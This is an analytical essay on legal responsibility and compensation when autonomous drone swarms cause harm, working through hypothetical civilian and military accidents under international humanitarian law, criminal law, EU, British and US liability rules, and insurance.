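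A board also adds people who could share the blame if they had the data and the power to act but did nothing, so each member needs a defined task. A small mountain-rescue team might struggle to support its own board, but could perhaps share one with other teams.

No board would have predicted the accident in the mist, and Winfield and colleagues accept that a risk assessment can miss things. An investigation could still discover what the lights had done. An operator who knew of the finding and then flew the same drones in the same conditions would be to blame for a second collision. But under the proposal the investigators report to the swarm's own board, so other operators would learn of the danger only if that board published the finding.

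## Who answers for a swarm in war?

When a search swarm hits a helicopter, something has plainly gone wrong, but an armed swarm may kill people exactly as its commander intended. Some civilian deaths in war are also lawful, so a court would first have to decide whether a death was unlawful.

Suppose an army captain launches ten armed drones over a road to destroy troop carriers. All ten attack once six of them identify a vehicle as a target. The sun is low, and the seven drones with the same camera model mistake a bus for a troop carrier. The group destroys the bus and kills the civilians on board. Nobody approved that target. The state, the captain and the captain's superiors might each have to answer for the deaths, under different legal tests.

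### The state

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual test in 2001. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is easy here because, under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a party to a war answers for all acts of the members of its armed forces. The captain is a member and launched the drones, so the launch was the state's act even though software picked out the bus. It would have been the state's act even if the captain had broken orders.

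Proving a breach is harder. The law of war forbids attacks aimed at civilians, attacks that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets, and attacks expected to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage. It does not forbid every attack that kills civilians, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is a breach. The passengers' families would probably have to show that the army used a weapon it could not direct properly or failed to take precautions.

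They would not have to show which officer made the decisive error, which is an advantage with a swarm. The army's testers may have known about the glare and its planners about the quorum, but both groups worked for the same state, whereas in the valley that knowledge was divided among three firms.

The main weakness of holding the attacking state responsible is enforcement. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states, and only if they consent. In 2012 it ruled that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity by hearing civil claims over Nazi war crimes. Victims' families would therefore usually depend on their own government to press a claim, or on the attacking state's willingness to pay.

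### The captain

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person is guilty of a crime only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless the statute provides otherwise. For a consequence such as a death, intent means that the person either meant to cause it or was aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. In 2014 the court's appeals judges read the second option as requiring virtual certainty.

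The captain meant to destroy troop carriers, so only the second option could apply. If the captain knew that seven cameras failed in low sun, saw that the sun was low and knew a bus was due, the mistake was close to certain. It was not if the captain knew only that glare caused this mistake on one evening in ten. Suppose this captain launches the swarm on thirty evenings, with a bus on the road each time. The chance of destroying at least one bus is about 96 per cent, but the risk on any one evening, even after the first bus is destroyed, is still one in ten, which is far from virtual certainty. A prosecutor who had to prove intent for a particular attack might never succeed.

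Recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, would describe this captain's conduct well. Judges have disagreed about whether it is enough for guilt. One chamber of the court ruled in 2007 that a person could be guilty for knowingly accepting a risk, but another rejected this in 2009. In 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted a general over the siege of Sarajevo, holding that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. National courts can also apply a lower standard than Article 30.

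Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it, and gives the example of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths, given that the operators had chosen only a type of target.

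The same question would arise if an ordinary missile clipped a building. A prosecutor might do better to ask whether the people who chose a petrol station as the target knew the attack would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Launching an attack with that knowledge is a war crime, and the charge would concern a decision people made before the drone took off.

Commanders' legal duties cover whatever they launch, and some hold that this already makes them liable. An army can also discipline an officer for carelessness, but neither the duties nor the discipline makes the officer a war criminal. In 2015 an American aircraft with a human crew mistakenly attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges because it judged the mistake unintentional. The difficulty over intent therefore predates autonomous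 weapons, though swarms may make it more common.

### The captain's superiors

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control if the crimes resulted from their failure to control those forces properly, they knew or should have known of the crimes, and they failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

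In law the drones are weapons, not the captain's subordinates, so the captain's guilt depends on Article 30 and its test of virtual certainty. Article 28 has a much lower bar, "should have known", but it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a drone cannot commit one because it has no intent. The captain also cannot hand a drone over for prosecution.

The article does apply to a colonel in charge of the captain. If the captain deliberately sent the swarm after buses, a colonel who should have known and did nothing could also be guilty under this lower standard. If the captain was merely careless, there was no crime for the colonel to prevent, so the court may be unable to convict either of them, even if the colonel was careless too.

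### Precautions when the group is hard to predict

The duty to take precautions covers carelessness more directly. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a crime under the Rome Statute, but the state is responsible for it.

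The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that if no person chooses the final target, an attack begins when someone activates the weapon. Activation is the last point at which a person can assess the attack. The commander must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC argues that this is possible only under strict limits on targets, place and time.

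The right limit on a mission depends on how the swarm fails. Suppose a bus passes every ten minutes, and the swarm has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking each one for a troop carrier, independently of the others. Over an hour, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 47 per cent. Cutting the mission to ten minutes reduces it to 10 per cent. If the swarm instead mistakes every bus for a troop carrier because of glare, which occurs one evening in ten, the chance is 10 per cent for either mission, though the longer one could destroy six buses rather than one. In that case, the captain would do better to avoid the glare by waiting until noon.

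A captain who cannot predict what the swarm will do can, for example, close the road, have a person confirm each target, or keep a radio link open so that someone can call off the attack. If the effects would still be too unpredictable, the captain has to use another weapon or not attack.

The ICRC argues that the emergent behaviour of complex swarms can be known only as probabilities, so a commander could hardly anticipate their effects. It concludes that such weapons, if based on machine learning, would probably be indiscriminate by nature, which would make them unlawful everywhere.

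That seems too broad. Artillery shells scatter, and gunners also work with probabilities. The important questions are whether anyone has measured the probabilities for a swarm of that size in similar conditions, and how bad the worst plausible result would be. A focus on machine learning could also leave out the captain's swarm, because seven similar cameras and a count of six are enough to produce its mistake without a learned group policy.

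### How a person can command a swarm

How much the captain can predict depends partly on what kind of order the swarm accepts. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN disarmament institute UNIDIR, describe five approaches:

| Order | Example | Left to the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| A specific task | Go to area B, find red objects and surround them | How to move and divide the work |
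| A broad intention | Secure a perimeter | Working out what that requires |
| A stored behaviour | Run the search program | Movement, avoidance and coordination |
| Approval of a plan | Accept or refuse an action the drones propose | Making the proposal and carrying it out |
| Limits of time and place | Stay inside this box | Everything that happens inside it |

The US Air Force had to get used to limits like those in the last row. When it began testing the Perdix drones, planners asked for a flight plan for each one, but the drones worked out their own paths in flight, so the planners had to specify a box of airspace instead.

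The study also compares four ways of passing orders within the swarm. One drone can instruct all the others, or several squad leaders can each instruct a group. The order can also go to the whole swarm at once, leaving the drones to work out how to follow it, or the drones can select from a library of stored behaviours. A single controlling drone makes the swarm more predictable, but the enemy can cripple the swarm by destroying that drone. An order to the whole swarm avoids that weakness but makes the swarm less predictable. Stored behaviours are more predictable, but work badly in situations that nobody programmed for.

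These rankings are judgements rather than test results. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli drew on published research, 21 interviews and a focus group of 15 experts, when no armed force had a swarm in operational use. The trade-off still matters legally, because an army that buys a swarm built to survive jamming and losses may give up some of the predictability its officers need to take precautions. The purchase would then limit where a captain could lawfully use the swarm, perhaps years later.

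Ekelhof and Persi Paoli think people may still be able to control drones that coordinate with one another. They argue that as a swarm grows, people have to control it as a whole rather than drone by drone. They add that there is not yet a general method for explaining how individual drones' rules produce group behaviour, which makes that kind of control hard to check.

### Does the composition rule settle who decided?

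Oktenli's July 2026 essay for the Lieber Institute argues that it does, because the design fixes in advance where a human decision comes in. Oktenli compares three patterns, to which the last column adds the captain's bus:

| Pattern | Oktenli's example | Who is accountable | The bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every drone's own threshold must be met | Small Ukrainian drone teams early in the war | Fairly easy to trace, through recorded human confirmations | Survives, because three drones recognise it |
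| Enough drones must succeed | Ukraine's growing use of coordinated autonomy | Hard to trace, because responsibility spreads across the group | Destroyed, if "enough" means six drones agreeing |
| One leads and the others follow | Russian long-range strike packages | Easy to locate in principle, but followers inherit the leader's errors | Destroyed, if the leader has one of the seven cameras |

The first pattern makes people accountable only if people confirm the target. Ten programs could each apply their own threshold and attack when all ten agree. That would make mistakes rarer, but no person would have approved the target.

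Oktenli's second pattern is a way of judging success. Operation Spider's Web could lose many drones and still succeed, yet each drone had a pilot, so each strike had someone who could answer for it. The captain's quorum, by contrast, determines whether the group attacks at all.

In the third pattern, the leader may itself be a drone, so knowing which drone made a decision does not reveal which person did. Oktenli accepts this and asks whether the person who set the leader's parameters understood what the followers would do.

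The rule about when a person must approve an action therefore matters at least as much as the composition rule. A commander may be able to add an approval requirement, or shrink the area, for a single mission. A person always makes at least the decision to launch. If the design requires no approval after that, the person who launches the swarm has to judge everything it might do.

Oktenli's practical advice is still sound despite these objections. Lawyers who review a new weapon should be able to say where human judgement comes in for each mode of operation, and a commander's legal adviser should understand how the drones combine their readings. Reviewers of the captain's swarm would have had to record that no human judgement came in after launch, and that might have prompted someone to ask about the buses.

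Requiring a person to approve each strike does not guarantee that they exercise much judgement, though. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza. Operators often spent only twenty seconds on each one before authorising a strike. An investigator could identify who approved such a strike, but would learn little about whether that person had really checked the target.

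### What states agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. The United States argues that existing law already requires human judgement and that commanders, operators and those who design or approve weapons remain accountable. At a meeting in March 2026, according to the same Lieber Institute analysis, its delegation rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". More than 70 states at the meeting supported a binding standard of human control.

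An expert group under the treaty adopted a report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. The draft, as described in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons when their effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also called for testing in realistic and varied conditions, and for weapons whose operation is predictable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch (2026) singled out a provision for oversight by a "responsible chain of command". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed an earlier version's statement that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and added that responsibility means little without human control.

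Delegations accepted the wording by consensus but disagreed about its effect. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law. A different delegation wanted to keep "human control" because it helps determine who is legally responsible for a violation (United Nations transcript).

The ICRC endorsed the draft as a basis for a treaty but wanted two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. Such weapons may not recognise that someone is wounded or surrendering, and the ICRC warns that a swarm could strike so many such people that no survivors remain. The second would restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because the status of other objects can change. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be purely civilian by the afternoon.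 This limit would not have protected the captain's bus, because the swarm was searching for troop carriers, which are military by nature, and misidentified the bus.

On 21 November 2026 the treaty's review conference agreed to further talks, aiming to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether those rules will be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) also describes a majority in favour of a binding agreement and reluctance among countries that have the technology. Three days after the decision, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council in *ICRC president* (2026) that no weapon should put fighting "beyond the limits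 of human control".

The talks will also have to settle what counts as one weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the expert group, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a single system, made up of one or more weapons and other technology, that can find, choose and attack a target without a person intervening. Ten coordinated drones could be one such system. If so, the group as a whole would have to be predictable, and testing each drone separately would not be enough.

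Many swarms might still fall outside the rules. The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that are autonomous only in how they navigate or home in on a target someone has already chosen. It would not cover the five Auterion drones that attacked a tank, because their operator picked every aim point. If a much larger swarm attacked chosen targets and its drones pushed one another off course into a house, rules on target selection might not apply. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also objects that the experts' text assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these weapons.

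### Paying without proof of a crime

In 2016 the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed making states liable for "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. Under her proposal, a state would pay for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons, even if no individual was guilty of a crime. In 2022 she widened the idea to cover civilian harm from any act of war, lawful or not.

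Under the first version, the families of the bus passengers would still have to prove a serious violation, while under the second they would have to prove only that the state's swarm caused the deaths. The second version suits swarms well because the families would not need to know which drones had misidentified the bus, who set the quorum or what the captain expected, which are the hardest facts to establish. Proving whose drones did it could still be difficult on a crowded battlefield, especially if the attacking army holds the only logs.

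The wider version also avoids a bad incentive. Suppose a swarm kills two civilians per hundred attacks and artillery in the same role kills five. If states had to pay compensation only for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, an army could save money by choosing the artillery. If they had to pay for every civilian death, the artillery would cost two and a half times as much in compensation as the swarm.

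States sometimes pay victims' families without admitting fault. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability. But the families waited eight years, and the payment depended on a settlement between the two governments.

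A 1972 treaty also provides a precedent for a binding rule. It makes a state that launches a satellite liable for damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if no one was careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union paid three million. Armed states would be accepting far greater liability under a similar rule for swarms, because satellites rarely hit anything, while a war can kill thousands of civilians.

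Critics could also object that a rich state might treat compensation as the price of careless attacks. Prosecutions and the duty to take precautions would therefore still be needed.

The American view that existing law is enough is right about who has duties. The captain had to take precautions, the army had to field a weapon it could direct, and the state answers for both. The view is much weaker on what happens to the families if everyone met those duties or nobody can prove a breach. A war torts rule would help them, but it would bind only states that accepted it, and the United States, Russia and Israel have opposed even the binding rules on autonomous weapons that about 100 countries wanted.

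## Who pays when a civilian swarm does harm?

Ordinary law already gives victims of a civilian swarm ways to get compensation, so they don't need a war torts rule. They can prove that somebody was careless, rely on a rule that makes an aircraft's owner pay regardless of fault, or prove that a product was defective. Which of these works depends on who the victim is, where they were and what they lost.

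Suppose the drone that hits the helicopter in the valley then falls on a walker, whose injuries cost €1 million. The helicopter crash-lands, and its pilot's injuries cost €2 million. The helicopter is worth €5 million and belongs to a rescue company. The operator owns all ten drones.

### Proving that somebody was careless

To win a negligence claim, the victims would have to prove that the operator breached a duty of care and that the breach caused the harm. In the valley case, they have good evidence because the operator knew about the helicopter and could have called its pilot before each crossing.

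The claim is much harder to win if the operator took sensible precautions. Hartmann, Jueptner and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomous Drones and Legal Uncertainties*, analyse an accident in which an autonomous drone, flown by a qualified operator with permission, hits a bridge and falls on a passer-by. Following the rules does not protect an operator who was careless in some other way. But it is unclear what care English law requires of someone whose drone steers itself, and courts would have to reason by analogy from older cases.

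Victims who don't know whose mistake caused their injury may sue everyone involved. After a drone injured a boy at the Orlando light show, his mother sued the city and four companies for negligence and product liability, according to DroneDJ's *Mother sues Orlando after holiday drone show injures child* (2025). ClickOrlando (2025) names the companies as Sky Elements, two Uvify companies and SPH Engineering. Sky Elements produced the show with Uvify's drones and SPH Engineering's flight software. To win against all four companies, her lawyers would have to connect the injury to each one's mistake or product.

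### Owners who pay regardless of fault

Under section 76 of Britain's Civil Aviation Act 1982, an aircraft's owner is strictly liable, and so must pay for the harm it causes to people or property "on land or water" even if nobody was careless. Hartmann and colleagues have little doubt that a drone counts as an aircraft, whether or not a person is steering it. An owner can pay less by showing that the victim was partly to blame, but hijacking and hacking are no defence, as Leloudas and Bulut explain in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Strict Product Liability in the UK*.

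The walker would need to prove only that the operator's drone caused the injury. This rule is very useful to the victims of a swarm because nobody would have to explain the quorum or the glare to a judge. But the pilot and the helicopter were in the air, so the rule would probably not cover them, and the pilot and the rescue company would have to prove negligence or a defect.

German strict liability also covers people in other aircraft, and applies even if lightning brings the drone down. The liable person is the *Halter*, who uses the aircraft for their own benefit and controls its use, whether or not they own it. However, the law caps liability, according to Hartmann and colleagues at 750,000 accounting units (roughly €900,000) for an aircraft under 500 kilograms. The valley's three claimants would have to share that amount and prove fault to get the rest of their €8 million. Because the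 cap depends on the weight of "the aircraft", lawyers could also argue over whether one cap or ten would apply when a swarm causes damage together.

The British rule can make an owner pay even if they had no control over the flight. If the operator had hired the drones without a crew for a week, the hire company would be liable. For a hire longer than 14 days, the operator would be liable instead.

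An owner who is liable only because of such a rule can try to recover the money from others. Western Australia's *Damage by Aircraft Act 1964*, which closely follows the British wording, entitles that owner to an indemnity from anyone else who is legally liable for the damage.

### What the new European product rules change

Under product liability, a victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove carelessness. The EU has replaced its 1985 rules with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Each country must write the directive into its own law. Germany published its new law in October,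 but Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

The directive now explicitly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a drone or on a distant server, so the valley's rule designer counts as a manufacturer. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any business, but a firm that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software. An integrator that used the open-source autopilot ArduPilot could therefore have to pay for harm caused by a volunteer's bug.

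A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, and any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. An explanatory passage adds that manufacturers should remain liable if they design a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. A firm that sells a swarm for its emergent behaviour would therefore struggle to avoid liability by arguing that the behaviour was unexpected. A printed warning about glare would not necessarily protect the camera maker, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

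Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. They cannot use this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control, and they keep control for as long as they can supply updates. If the integrator sent the valley drones an update that lowered the quorum to five, it would be liable for any resulting defect, even years after selling them. The same applies if the drones learn a dangerous behaviour through software that the integrator still controls. Claims normally expire ten years after the product first reaches the market, but a substantial modification restarts this period.

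The directive also helps victims with evidence. A walker could hardly find out alone how ten drones counted their reports. Once the walker has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that is easy to understand. The court must presume a defect if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, for example by lacking a flight log that the law requires;
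- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only needs to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work. The rescue company would therefore get nothing for its helicopter under these rules.

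### The AI proposal that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025), and it formally withdrew it that October. In 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, but the centre-right objected to more regulation (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

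This proposal's loss matters most for claims that the product rules do not cover. The rescue company would have to sue for negligence over its €5 million helicopter and depend on national law for access to the swarm's logs and any help in proving causation.

### Britain and the United States

Britain still uses its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European rules. Leloudas and Bulut doubt that the Act covers software supplied separately from the drone and argue that it needs reform.

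American product liability is mostly state law, and it generally recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. For a design defect, many states require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. That should be possible in the valley, because the integrator could have fitted no more than five cameras of the same model. Whether software counts as a product on its own is less settled. American victims need special disclosure rules less, because ordinary pre-trial procedure lets them demand documents and question witnesses. But most states require proof of negligence when an aircraft injures someone on the ground, and only a few make the owner strictly liable.

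### When every drone is sound

Product liability claims often focus on a defective part. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a paper on interacting AI agents, points out that such claims are poorly suited to cases where every component works within its specification. A court would face this problem with the valley swarm if it examined the drones one at a time. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), which considers street-cleaning robots, notes that the defect may instead lie in how a firm combined the components.

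If the integrator sold the ten drones as one system, that system is the product. The public can reasonably expect a search swarm to stay out of occupied airspace when low sun blinds one model of camera. The swarm could therefore be defective even if every camera and every line of code met its specification.

The product is harder to identify if the operator buys five drones from each of two makers and connects them through a shared message format. No firm sold the whole swarm, and each maker could say that its own drones are safe. A court could still ask whether each maker should have foreseen the effect of the other's drones. But under the directive, a maker does not become responsible for a connection merely by making it technically possible.

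The operator might then count as the manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes anyone who produces a product for their own use. An operator that assembled a swarm and flew it commercially could therefore be liable without fault. The same could apply to an operator that expanded a finished swarm from ten drones to forty, if the original risk assessment had not foreseen the change and the change made the swarm more dangerous. Courts have not yet decided such cases.

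### Several causes, or one unknown cause

Together, the seven cameras from one firm pass the but-for test, because the crossing would not have happened without them, although no single "clear" report passes it. If seven makers had each supplied one drone with poor low-sun vision, each could truthfully say that the crossing would have happened anyway. American courts have rejected this excuse in cases where two fires merged and destroyed a house that either would have destroyed alone. They could extend that reasoning to the seven makers even though, unlike either fire, no single report was enough to send the group across.

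Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full amount from any party that is liable for the same harm. That party must then pursue the others for their shares. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes this as the courts' fallback when they cannot separate the causes, and the directive requires it for product claims. The rule protects the victim if some of the parties are bankrupt. If the integrator, the designer and the camera maker were all liable for the pilot's €2 million but only the camera maker had any money, it would have to pay the whole sum.

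Many American states have restricted this rule. In Texas, for example, a defendant generally pays only its own percentage unless that percentage is more than 50. If the camera maker's share were 20 per cent, the pilot would get the equivalent of €400,000. Such rules require a court to assign percentages, but causal models can give different shares depending on which choices the analyst lists.

Sometimes a victim cannot show which of several people caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third, and a pellet hit his eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held both men liable unless one could prove that his shot had not caused the injury. The rule would suit a case in which two careless operators fly identical drones over a park and one of the drones falls on a visitor and is too badly burned to identify.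 It does not suit the valley case, where the seven reports had a combined effect and investigators may well know which drone hit the helicopter. Both hunters had been careless, so it would also be unfair to apply the rule to an operator who had taken proper care.

Market-share liability goes further. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court considered claims by women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. Many firms had sold the drug, and the women often could not tell whose version their mothers had taken. The court allowed them to recover from each firm they sued in proportion to its share of the market.

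Dividing liability by market share could work for a standard part, such as a battery that three firms make to the same faulty design and that leaves no identifiable remains after a fire. If the firms have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market, they would pay €500,000, €300,000 and €200,000 of a €1 million claim. The rule is poorly suited to whole drones, because models differ in how dangerous they are, and serial numbers or logs usually identify the maker. Many American courts have also refused to adopt it.

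A European proposal would better serve the victims of a mixed swarm. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies (2019), which advised the European Commission, suggested treating some combinations of products as a single "commercial and technological unit". As Devillier summarises it, a victim would have to show that at least one element caused the damage, but not which one, and all the firms in the unit would be jointly liable. Pinsent Masons lists the tests as joint marketing, technical interdependence and how exclusively the elements work together. Two makers that advertised a ready-made mixed swarm would probably qualify, but two whose drones merely used the same public radio standard might not. The group also wanted missing logs to count against the firm that should have kept them. The directive similarly rewards disclosure, but it did not adopt the idea of a unit.

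### Who pays for the valley accident?

If the operator and the integrator are separate firms, the two sets of rules put the first bill in different places:

| Loss | British strict liability for aircraft | New EU product rules |
|---|---|---|
| Walker's injuries, €1 million | Operator pays, as the drones' owner | Integrator pays if the swarm was defective |
| Pilot's injuries, €2 million | Probably outside the rule | Integrator pays if the swarm was defective |
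| Rescue company's helicopter, €5 million | Probably outside the rule | Outside the rules |

Under the British rule, the operator or its insurer pays the walker €1 million, then tries to recover it from the integrator, the designer or the camera maker. Leloudas and Bulut warn that contracts between businesses often limit such claims. The operator could therefore end up paying for a defect it could not have detected. If the law extended strict liability to harm in the air, the operator would initially owe €8 million.

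Under the product rules, the integrator owes the walker and the pilot €3 million. They could also sue the designer or the camera maker if either supplied a defective component. But the camera maker has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the swarm, which seems likely here because the integrator chose seven identical cameras. The designer has the same defence if it set the quorum on the integrator's instructions.

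The operator's failure to call the helicopter does not reduce what the integrator owes the victims. National law may let the integrator recover part of the money from the operator afterwards. Suppose a court assigns 50 per cent of the responsibility to the integrator, 30 to the operator and 20 to the designer. The integrator pays the victims €3 million, then recovers €900,000 from the operator and €600,000 from the designer, leaving it to bear €1.5 million. If the designer is a small software firm, the integrator may have agreed by contract not to seek money from it, and would then bear €2.1 million. That agreement would not stop the victims from suing the designer.

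The two systems differ most over the accident in the mist, which nobody could have foreseen. The British operator would still have to pay the walker, and would probably have no one to recover the money from. Under the directive, the integrator could escape liability by proving that even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Countries can remove this defence for particular types of product, but where it remains, the walker might get nothing from the integrator.

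### Insuring drones that fail together

Making the operator pay first helps little if the operator has no money. Commercial drone operators in the EU and Britain must therefore carry third-party insurance. For aircraft under 500 kilograms, the minimum is 750,000 accounting units per accident. That would nearly cover the walker's injuries, but only about a ninth of all the losses in the valley. In the United States, Part 107 does not require liability insurance. Australia has strict liability for damage by aircraft, but in 2016 the Australian Lawyers Alliance pointed out that federal law did not require drone operators to insure against it, and that operators were often hard to identify after an accident.

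Swarms are also harder to insure than the same number of separate drones. Suppose each of ten drones has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a €1 million loss in a season. The expected cost is €10,000 a season. If the drones fail independently, the chance of two or more losses is only about 1 in 22,000. If a shared fault always brings down all ten together, the expected cost is the same, but one season in 1,000 costs €10 million. An insurer that examined only each drone's record could charge the right average premium and still hold far too little in reserve.

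Hartmann and colleagues found insurers willing to cover commercial drones in 2022. For a swarm, an insurer could ask for a safety case that covers the whole group, or charge more if most of the drones use the same model of camera.

### Should the operator or the integrator pay?

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests assigning liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the valley, the operator could have called the helicopter's pilot or waited for better light. The integrator could have prevented one camera model from forming a majority. The operator might not have known that such a majority was a problem.

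Hartmann and colleagues worry that if operators always pay, manufacturers have less reason to improve their collision-avoidance systems. How much less depends on how often operators recover the money. Suppose a swarm has a 1 in 200 chance of causing the €8 million accident over its lifetime, so the expected loss is €40,000. Better cameras would prevent the accident and cost €20,000, so they are worth buying. But if operators recover their losses from the integrator in only one case out of four, the integrator can expect to save only €10,000 by fitting them. It then has no financial reason to fit them unless customers are willing to pay for them.

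If only the integrator had to pay for harm, the operator would have less reason to take precautions, even ones as easy as a radio call.

Leloudas and Bulut want the law to put more pressure on manufacturers. Of 54 British drone incidents in 2024, they attribute 14 to failed systems or components and 12 to lost data links, together 48 per cent. This only partly supports their case, since a link can fail because the operator flew behind a hill. Another 24 incidents involved a loss of control, for which either the pilot or the machine could have been at fault.

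It would be better for the operator's insurer to pay all the victims first, including those in other aircraft. If the insurer proved a defect, it could then recover the money from the integrator, minus a share for any carelessness by the operator. The law would have to stop integrators from excluding such claims by contract. Victims could usually identify the operator from the drone's registration, and an insurer is much better equipped than an injured person to argue technical questions about quorums and cameras. Operators who assembled their own swarms could recover only from the makers of defective parts, so they would have good reason to check for shared weaknesses before take-off.
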